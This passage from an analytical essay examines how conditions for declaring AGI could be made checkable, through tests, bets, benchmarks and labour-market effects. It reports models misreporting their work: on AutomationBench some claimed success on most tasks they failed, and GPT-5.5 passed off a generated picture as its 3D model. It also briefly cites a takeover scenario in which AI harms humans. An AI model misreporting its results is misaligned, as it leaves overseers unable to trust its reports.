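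Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that a declaration of AGI has no implications for anyone. A declaration matters if a contract or law attaches consequences to it, however arbitrary the threshold. Their objection that adoption is slow is also weaker for effects that don't depend on the wider economy. They grant that AI might come to improve itself without humans limiting the pace, and they want early warning systems for that. Such a system needs a measurable trigger, agreed beforehand. Their case against AGI as a milestone is therefore compatible with checkable conditions for particular dangers, which is close to what Cotra and Toner want.

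### A different goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes replacing AGI as a target with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Its four authors, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, define SAI as the capacity to learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

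They argue that a goal must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they reject existing definitions on these grounds. In their view, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is not feasible, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they call a specialised set of skills "general". Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers play far better. The definition in OpenAI's charter is not assessable, because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing list of jobs.

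Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have little of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right about the brain, since Hassabis and Musk are describing an ideal limit and the paper is describing what a person can do in a lifetime. The dispute has little bearing on whether outsiders can check a claim, because they can test whether AI matches an educated adult just as easily even if "general" is the wrong word for the result.

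SAI would itself make a poor condition for a declaration. How fast a system learns a given task can be measured, but the definition covers every task people can do, which is as open-ended as the list of jobs in OpenAI's charter. It sets no deadline for learning each task, and it also includes tasks outside human ability if they have "utility", a term the paper deliberately leaves undefined. Researchers can work towards a goal with these gaps, but a judge would have to fill them before deciding whether a system had reached it.

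## Conditions stated as tasks, challenges or required mechanisms

A judge can apply a condition only if it specifies what the system must do, who decides, what help the system may have and what counts as failure. Most proposed conditions for AGI specify the task but leave at least one of the other three open. They also differ in what a result would prove. Failing a condition rules a system out if every AGI would meet it, and passing shows that the system is an AGI if only an AGI could meet it. Few conditions support both conclusions. For example, an AGI with a capable robot body should be able to make coffee, but a robot that can do nothing else could also pass that test.

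### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. In a 1952 radio broadcast he described a variant in which the machine has to convince a significant proportion of a jury that it is human. He set no pass mark, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Some competition organisers later treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot, fooled 33% at one competition by posing as a 13-year-old from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its mistakes.

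The Loebner Prize, a series of practical Turing tests held from 1991 to 2019, had similar trouble. Its first winner, a simple program, succeeded partly by imitating human typing errors. Until 1995 the rules limited each conversation to a single topic, and in 2003 judges had only five minutes with each contestant.

The trials that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 had better controls. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell them apart would pick the program half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time with the persona. GPT-4o, without the persona, was picked 21% of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, at 23%. The same model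 therefore clearly passed or clearly failed depending on a short set of instructions. Judges who took GPT-4.5 for the person were probably responding to its manner more than its ability.

A question on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, sets stricter terms. The conversation must last at least two hours, so the five-minute trials of GPT-4.5 were too short to qualify. The judges and the human competitors must all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges must try to identify the machine, while the human competitors try to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. Metaculus administrators decide whether a published trial qualifies, and try to exclude any that involved cheating or conflicts of interest.

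This test gets easier for the machine as more people take part. Against one person, the machine has to seem more human than that person to half the judges. Against five, it passes if half the judges mistake any of the five for the machine. It could therefore pass even if the other half identified it correctly, which is three times as many as would do so by guessing among the six candidates.

### Coffee and a university degree

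The coffee test requires physical work in an unfamiliar place. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the version often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The machine would have to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, search the cupboards and work out which button to press. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running list of abilities, lists making coffee in a strange kitchen among the things a median person can do.

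The coffee test needs an unfamiliar home because a robot could make coffee in its developer's laboratory by repeating rehearsed movements. But the usual wording doesn't specify a judge, a time limit, whether a remote operator is allowed, or how many homes the machine must succeed in. The test also measures dexterity as well as intelligence, so a system that understood the kitchen perfectly could fail because its gripper couldn't open a jar.

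Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Universities already have examiners, pass marks and rules about outside help, so less has to be specified for this test than for the coffee test. But a degree takes three or four years. Developers would replace the model several times in that period, and someone would have to decide whether the upgraded system was still the same student. Language models can already pass many university exams, but the test also requires much else, such as working with other students and remembering lectures from months earlier. There is no well-known full trial of either the coffee test or the student test.

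Other single-task conditions are much narrower. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, records that the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that Taelin's company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step) as competently as Taelin could. The review marks the forecast false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Claude would very likely meet Taelin's condition, which is easy to check but tests only one skill.

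### The Marcus–Brundage list

A varied list is harder to pass with one specialised skill. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out the ten tasks in a bet between Marcus and Brundage. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

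They describe four of the tasks as reasonable to expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The levels in the table assume that the tasks appear in that order.

| Task, shortened | Human level | What judges might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | Ordinary | How many films and questions are enough |
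| Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary | How few errors "reliably" permits |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary | An amendment asks for *New York Times* quality, which few adults reach |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary | Whether a game resembles ones used in training |
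| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Whom a brief has to persuade |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language description | Expert | How anyone can show that no bugs remain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Exceptional | Whether to compare them with winners or merely strong entries |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Exceptional | Whether judges can assess a script without a film |
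| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Exceptional | How soon anyone can recognise such a discovery |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Exceptional | Little, after a later clarification |

The book, screenplay and discovery tasks allow only "little or no human involvement". A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, and it may consult anyone and deliberate for months. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree. The suggested guideline for reasonable resources is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

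The panel will judge whether each task is technically feasible by the deadline, so that AI does not lose merely because no company saw a commercial reason to attempt one. However, the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done instead of observing what it did, which makes their verdict harder for others to check.

The mathematician Daniel Litt and the computer scientist Ernest Davis helped clarify the proof task. To succeed, a system must now convert 20 out of 20 papers, all based on mathematics that is already in formal libraries or can be added with only a little more reading. The rule is clear but strict, since a system that converted 95% of such papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

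The eight-task threshold is also higher than it looks. A system that completed all six tasks that Marcus and Brundage expect of ordinary adults and experts would still need two of the four at the limit of human ability. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to these tasks after helping to develop a definition of AGI with Hendrycks and others, but the bet came before that definition. The objection to the tasks is stronger, but it matters only if people treat the list as a minimum requirement. Marcus and Brundage say that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and they don't say that a system with six isn't AGI.

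Forecasters initially favoured Marcus. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave AI a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs by then. They evidently expected AI to complete many of the tasks, but not eight of them by the end of 2027.

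In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten, in a post that *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes. Results since then make that assessment look dated for at least some of the list:

- **Discovery.** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a result of the highest calibre, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Since Alpöge worked with Claude, the judges would also have to decide whether the human involvement was little enough.
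- **Proof conversion.** The same proof shows great skill at writing formal mathematics. It doesn't directly show that Claude can translate other people's papers, but a trial on 20 papers would be cheap compared with the bet's budget.
- **Video games.** Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. This is an existing game rather than a new one. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of learning something unfamiliar, but they are much smaller than commercial games.

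None of these results amounts to eight successes, and a strict panel could reject all three. The deadline is more than a year away, and the result on *Slay the Spire* changed in six months.

### Cotra's milestones

Cotra's condition of a self-sufficient AI population requires a vast number of tasks. Planned Obsolescence explains that the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply and repair the buildings that house their chips. To keep making copies of themselves, they might at first rewrite their code so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would have to replace exhausted resources and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

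This condition depends on how people have deployed AI as well as what it can do. A model might be capable of running every power station, but if people still did the repairs, the AI population wouldn't yet be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this as an advantage because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work soon after it becomes possible.

Cotra chose the milestone because an AI that killed every human before it could maintain itself would also destroy itself. A judge could not test the condition directly, because that would require removing all humans. The closest safe trial might be an isolated supply chain that ran for several years without human labour, but even that would leave doubt about whether the AI could handle rare emergencies.

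Cotra has also proposed much smaller milestones, which are easier to check because they limit the help that AI may receive. One is to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a general-purpose harness. Another is to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including finding a date, tracking replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. A third is to turn a one-paragraph request into a simple story game with at least two hours of play.

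When Cotra reviewed the story-game milestone in 2026, two AI models judged that developers had probably already met it, citing games for sale that were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of their makers had given the AI far more guidance than one paragraph, but thought a good general-purpose harness could probably produce such a game. The finished games couldn't show whether the milestone had been met, because it also limited how much help the AI could receive.

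### Tasks that nobody announces

A developer can prepare for every condition described so far by training its system on the listed tasks. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps the task secret until the test begins. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

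The proposal specifies the equipment and the human standard, but not how many jobs the AI must do, how many judges should design them, or how a judge should compare two performances of different kinds. One successful week in a call centre would be little evidence that an AI could do accounting. Ng would welcome a contest in which every AI failed, because he thinks inflated claims about AGI mislead students choosing a career and executives choosing investments.

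Mantell and Stewart describe something close to a partial trial of Ng's idea. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its jobs. It concluded "not yet". The trial was only partial because the tasks came from one employer and didn't amount to several days of training and feedback. But it used work that people already do for pay, judged by an organisation that knows what good work looks like.

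On the forum of Ng's company, a reader responding to his piece in *The Batch* asks whether any human-designed task can be new enough to avoid familiar patterns. Probably none can, but people also rely on familiar patterns when they start a job. Ng's test only needs tasks varied enough that a developer can't predict which ones the judge will choose.

Legg suggests having a team look for cognitive tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team can't find any, the system counts as AGI for practical purposes. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Legg has also worked on more structured measures. Fortune reports that in March 2026 he and other Google DeepMind researchers published a proposal for measuring AGI.

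A search is harder to train for than a fixed exam because searchers can try more tasks and respond to what they find. A system that fails at one ordinary task in every 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing an exam of 100 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake, but a team that tries 5,000 tasks has a better than 99% chance of finding a failure. A developer that knows what sort of exam to expect can also fix only the failures that the exam would reveal. A search team can follow up on any failure it finds. For example, if the system forgets a colleague's name overnight, the team can try jobs that depend on remembering appointments, promises or corrections. The developer can prepare reliably only by making failures rare across all tasks, which is close to what AGI means.

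Automatic task generators are another way to avoid a fixed list. The AGI Society describes the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments and accommodates agents of different speeds and abilities. A generator can produce more environments than anyone could memorise. A developer who knows its rules can still train on its output, though a human team can change those rules.

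Deciding when to end a search is much harder. One good counterexample refutes a claim of AGI under Chollet's condition, but no number of failed attempts to find one proves that none exists. If the system fails none of 5,000 randomly chosen tasks, the team can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three in every 5,000 such tasks. Searchers who follow their hunches may find weaknesses faster, but they can't calculate such a limit because their tasks aren't a random sample.

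People would also fail an unlimited search for weaknesses. A team that studied one well-educated adult for months would eventually find something ordinary they couldn't do, such as reading a map or recognising a familiar face out of context. Legg's team could allow for this by searching for weaknesses in several people too, and comparing how long the searches took to find them.

If "hard for AI" includes using far more energy than a person, designers could also go on finding suitable tasks long after AI had learned to complete them all. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a participant's brain used would cost 0.067 cents per ARC-AGI-3 game at electricity prices. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, roughly 500,000 times as much, although OpenAI's price covers more than electricity.

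Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, not all of human intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". An open search avoids part of this problem because it isn't limited to one kind of task, but its result depends on the skill, time and budget of the searchers.

### Required mechanisms

Some researchers specify how an intelligent system must learn or represent the world. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) lists twelve such requirements and provides a public program that tests for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit inputs and has to predict the next input. The inputs have no meaning outside the test, so knowledge of language or physics helps little.

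Šprogar measures learning time by how many steps pass before the system predicts a whole sequence correctly:

$$\tau_A(\chi) = |\chi| \cdot m_A(\chi)$$

Here $\chi$ is the sequence, $|\chi|$ is its length, and $m_A(\chi)$ is the number of complete passes that system $A$ is given before its first perfect pass. If a sequence has five inputs and the system needs three passes, the learning time is 15 steps. If the system never learns the sequence, the learning time is infinite. There are about a quadrillion possible sequences of five ten-digit inputs, so no developer can have a system memorise them all.

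One requirement is an "uninformed start", which means that every copy of a system must begin in the same state, with no knowledge of its environment beyond the built-in biases that learning needs. Another is determinism, which means that the same history of inputs always produces the same internal state. Šprogar hypothesizes that a system that fails any of the twelve tests is not AGI. Passing all twelve doesn't prove that a system is AGI, because an engineer can read the public tests and build a program to pass them. A pass would be informative only if the developers hadn't known the tests, and Šprogar reports that no such pass has occurred.

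A system that met all twelve requirements but plainly wasn't intelligent would also refute the hypothesis. A more troubling case would be a system that does everything people can do but violates one of the requirements. The requirement of an uninformed start is especially open to question. Šprogar assumes that brains begin without an innate understanding of external inputs, while Chollet thinks people are born with some knowledge of objects, goals and number. The test for this requirement is also weak, because comparing new copies of a system can't reveal knowledge that they all share.

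Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, propose a mechanism that they consider necessary for superintelligence. A system should build an internal simulation of a situation, predict what would follow from different actions, choose one, and correct the simulation when events turn out differently. A model that only watches might learn that wet streets accompany umbrellas. One that simulates actions should also know that opening an umbrella won't make the street wet. They list five criteria for this ability:

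- keeping track of objects that are out of sight
- predicting the effects of an action, as distinct from what merely tends to come next
- comparing possible futures before acting
- compressing long experience into useful lessons
- correcting errors while a task is in progress

Their three illustrative tests check whether a system can predict where a released apple will go, discover the rules of a new game without a manual, and understand that someone who didn't see an object move may look for it in the old place. They set no pass marks for the tests and report no results. Most people pass all three, so success would show at most that a system has one ingredient of superintelligence.

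The game test shows why many researchers prefer to judge behaviour. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must also discover hidden rules without a manual, and Astra got nearly full marks with the adapter. Either Astra has situation perception, in which case an ordinary behavioural test was enough to detect it, or the game test can't establish that a system has the mechanism. An examiner would have to identify a simulation inside the model to tell which is true, and Yuan and Chua don't give a procedure for that.

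Morris and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging what a system does, whatever its method. If a missing mechanism makes a system fail at something, examiners can test for that failure. If its absence makes no difference to what the system does, it is hard to see why it should stop the system from being AGI. Mechanism requirements are more useful as a guide to where a system may fail. Legg's team could use a theory that a model lacks long-term compressed memory to decide which tasks to try first. When a developer may have trained on the behavioural tests, examiners can also use such theories to devise new tests that the training is less likely to have covered.

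### Astra and the proposed tests

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It drew partly on a survey from the 2020 AGI conference that covered the Turing, coffee and robot student tests and an employment test based on human jobs. Its comparison table also includes the Marcus–Brundage list.

The table cites only evidence from earlier GPT models, not trials of Astra, for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. This condition suited older programs, whose designers could usually trace an output back to rules they had written. It is much less selective for neural networks, because their developers often can't explain even ordinary outputs.

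The direct evidence on Astra comes from newer benchmarks. Besides ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics and office-work scores that OpenAI reported at launch, the AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work; and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. None of these three benchmarks tests whether Astra can work in a stranger's kitchen or take a degree course. The Society says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its wider survey covers robotics, autonomous scientific discovery and driving, where much of the established evidence comes from specialised systems.

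These gaps don't show that Astra would fail the older tests. Some of those tests would be cheap to run. A new Turing test, for example, needs little more than judges, volunteers and a chat program. The coffee test would need a robot, so a failure could come from the robot rather than from Astra.

### A checkable coffee test

The coffee test is a good candidate for rewriting because its result is easy to observe but its wording leaves almost everything else unspecified. A hypothetical university could turn it into a checkable condition as follows.

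| Original wording | What it leaves open | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine" | Which system, and how much human help | The developer registers one robot and one version of its software 30 days beforehand. Nobody may operate, advise or update it during the trials. |
| "can" | How reliable it must be | The robot gets one attempt in each of 20 homes and must succeed in at least 18. |
| "enter a stranger's home" | Who picks the home, and what the developer knows about it | The university picks the homes at random from 200 volunteers' and keeps the addresses and floor plans secret. |
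| "and make" | Time, damage and interruptions | The robot starts at the open front door and has 30 minutes. Breaking anything or needing a rescue is a failure. |
| "a pot of coffee" | What counts as coffee | The robot uses the resident's equipment and supplies to brew at least half a litre of hot coffee, with no grounds floating in it. |
| No human standard | Whether a person could do it | On another day, an adult who has never visited the home tries under the same rules. The university replaces any home where the adult fails. |
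| No judge | Who decides, and who can check | Two observers with no stake in the result apply the rules, and a third settles disagreements. The university publishes every recording, including failures. |

Requiring 18 successes makes it much harder to pass by luck. A robot that can make coffee in half of all suitable homes has about one chance in 5,000 of passing, while one that can do so in 95% of them has a 92% chance. Under the original wording, a single success might have been enough, and the weaker robot would have had a 50% chance of that.

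A specialised coffee robot could still meet every condition. To test for wider ability, the university could choose a different household chore for each home and reveal it only when the robot reached the front door. The developer would then have to prepare the robot for housework in general, and the university would have to show that the chores were varied enough to support a conclusion about abilities beyond housework.

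## Conditions stated as effects on work and profit

Every paid job consists of tasks that someone thinks are worth paying for, so the labour market supplies a longer list of tests than any panel of judges could write. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 relies on that list when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) found that this wording had stayed the same since at least March 2019, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

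People disagree about which systems meet this definition, even though it sounds concrete. The AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met it. Cotra rejected that claim in Planned Obsolescence, partly because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job.

### What the Charter leaves undecided

An examiner would need a list of work to test. "Economically valuable" might cover only paid work, or it might include unpaid work that others are paid to do, such as childcare. It might or might not include physical work. The list would also need a date. If AI takes over today's jobs and people move into new ones, a list updated to include the new jobs will keep gaining work that AI can't yet do, and AI might never outperform people at most of the work listed, however capable it became.

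The examiner would also have to decide which workers to compare the system with, and by what measure. A system might translate faster than an average translator but make more mistakes than a good one. "Highly autonomous" suggests little supervision, but it doesn't settle whether a bookkeeping system qualifies if an accountant checks every entry. The Charter doesn't mention cost, so a system that translated better than any person would outperform translators even if it cost $1,000 a page, which hardly anyone would pay.

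Because the Charter refers to "systems", a thousand programs that each did one job might together meet the definition, although none was general. Marcus and Brundage ruled out this kind of success in their bet. Finally, "outperform" could mean that AI can do most work better than people, or that it already does so in real workplaces, which could happen years later.

### Jobs, investments and profits

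Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs it can do acceptably measures its progress. Nilsson's test requires only acceptable work, while the Charter requires better work than people's, so a system that did every job slightly worse than a typical employee could pass the test without meeting the Charter's condition.

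Forecasters often use a threshold of 90% of jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes it as the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers have automated them. That ability is hard to confirm for jobs that nobody has let AI try.

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He offered this as a sign of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that making a million dollars online seemed a "misguided definition of human-level intelligence". Most people couldn't do it, so an AI that failed might still match them at nearly everything else.

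A lucky AI could also pass Suleyman's test. Suppose a program stakes all its money on a fair gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return. A developer who ran 50 copies would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success, and could announce that result. An examiner could prevent this by pooling the results, requiring 50 copies that started with $5 million in total to finish with $50 million. The examiner would also have to rule out fraud and count the cost of computing and human help.

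According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems with the "ability to generate" about $100 billion in total profit. Accountants can check a company's past profits, but judging its ability to generate future ones requires a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of what a system can do. A company that made $10 billion a year in profit from an unchanged chatbot would reach the total in ten years. A price war, meanwhile, could wipe out the profits of a company whose AI did everyone's job.

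### Benchmarks made from paid work

Several research teams have tested AI on the kinds of work people do for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared AI with professionals in 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used projects that freelancers had already completed. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulated office workflows based on those of customers of the software company Zapier. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected computer-based projects from more than 250 experts. The table gives the most recent score that is comparable with each benchmark's definition of success, and adds OpenAI's newer figure for *Agents' Last Exam*.

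| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public | An expert prefers the AI's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |
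| AutomationBench | More than 1,200 workflows across 47 simulated applications | Every required record is correct at the end, with no partial credit | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks in 55 fields | The work earns full marks, usually from an automatic check | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June); 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September, type of score unclear) |

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval around the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total within sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours each. Other experts then compared the results without being told which came from an AI.

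Whether AI "outperforms" people on GDPval depends on how ties are counted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied another 14%, for a win-or-tie rate of 74%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity. The standard GPT-5.2 model had a win-or-tie rate of 71%, but 21 points of that came from ties, so it beat the professional in only half of its comparisons, not in "most" of them.

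Newer GDPval results are harder to compare with human performance. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which ranks models by comparing their work with one another's. Brand and Burnham explain that this version leaves out the professionals' work. Vellum, an AI software company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 points on the second edition and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824. These scores show which model is better, but not how often either would beat a professional.

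In February 2026 the best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval. The projects on the Index take people 29 hours on average and mostly involve design, video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval consists mainly of research and writing. Someone who wanted to declare AGI under the Charter could therefore have cited GDPval, and a critic could have cited the Index. Neither benchmark samples all economically valuable work. For example, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes projects that need direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring.

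Scores on the Index have since risen quickly. The best score was 2.5% at launch. Import AI (2026) reported a best score of 16.1% in July, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives as 15.8%. Better test conditions contributed to the rise. The latest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their work, while the first models had one hour and little relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, so much of the later improvement probably came from better models.

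Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much money AI could save, which they call autoflation:

$$\text{Autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the cost of the freelancer's work on project $i$, and $A_i$ is the cost of the cheapest AI that completed it. If no AI succeeded, $A_i$ is infinite and the client pays the freelancer. Suppose two projects cost $200 each, and an AI completes one for $50 but fails at the other. The total cost falls from $400 to $250, so autoflation is 37.5%.

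This formula leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts. If most attempts fail, AI can cost more than a freelancer even when each attempt is cheap. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded about once in six attempts. A client who tried it on every project could spend as much as $950 per acceptable result, plus the cost of checking the work, while the average project cost $633. The real figure would be lower than $950, because the testers set the budget so that relatively few runs would use all of it.

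Checking is a large part of the cost because models often present bad work as good. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. On AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 91%. A worker who did this would need constant supervision, which is hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous".

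Scores on AutomationBench have also risen rapidly. The best model scored 9.9% in April 2026. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models went from 17.1% with Fable 5 to 31.4% with Fable 5.1, and OpenAI then reported 41.4% for Astra. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them easy, so these percentages don't represent shares of real office work. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 1.5% on the benchmark but 97% on a separate set of simple workflows. An office with mostly simple workflows could therefore automate far more than the benchmark score suggests.

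Scores on Agents' Last Exam depend heavily on whether partly finished work counts. This matters because a client who needs a finished building plan may get little benefit from one that is 60% right. In June, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks, but its average score with partial credit was roughly 42%. It earned full marks on none of the tasks in the hardest group. OpenAI's 59.3% for Astra could be either the share of tasks with full marks or an average that includes partial credit. The AGI Society and Vellum both repeat the figure without specifying which.

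Sun and colleagues argue that AI that saturated their benchmark could do the underlying work well enough for industry to adopt it. Brand and Burnham are more cautious about such benchmarks, because each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, ask colleagues for missing information and change course after feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time delegating tasks to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do.

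### What has happened to demand for workers

Freelance markets offer some of the clearest data on whether AI is replacing people, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who would get hired, and their hourly rates became more useful.

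Beginners seem to have lost the most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less, but part of the fall may have had other causes.

AI has also created some work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, but Huxiu also reports that the number of generative AI contracts grew by 90% in a year, while the average payment fell by 13%. An examiner who counted only the projects that disappeared would overestimate how much paid work AI had taken from people.

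These figures don't show that AI outperforms the freelancers it replaces. A café owner who would have paid $200 for a logo may settle for a worse one that costs almost nothing. Demand for designers would then fall even if every designer did better work than the AI. This is consistent with the Remote Labor Index, on which the best AI still failed to match the professional on about 84% of projects in July.

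### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the condition covers tasks or occupations. In a survey cited by *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, AI researchers' forecasts reached even odds in 2047 when the question was about every task and in 2116 when it was about every occupation.

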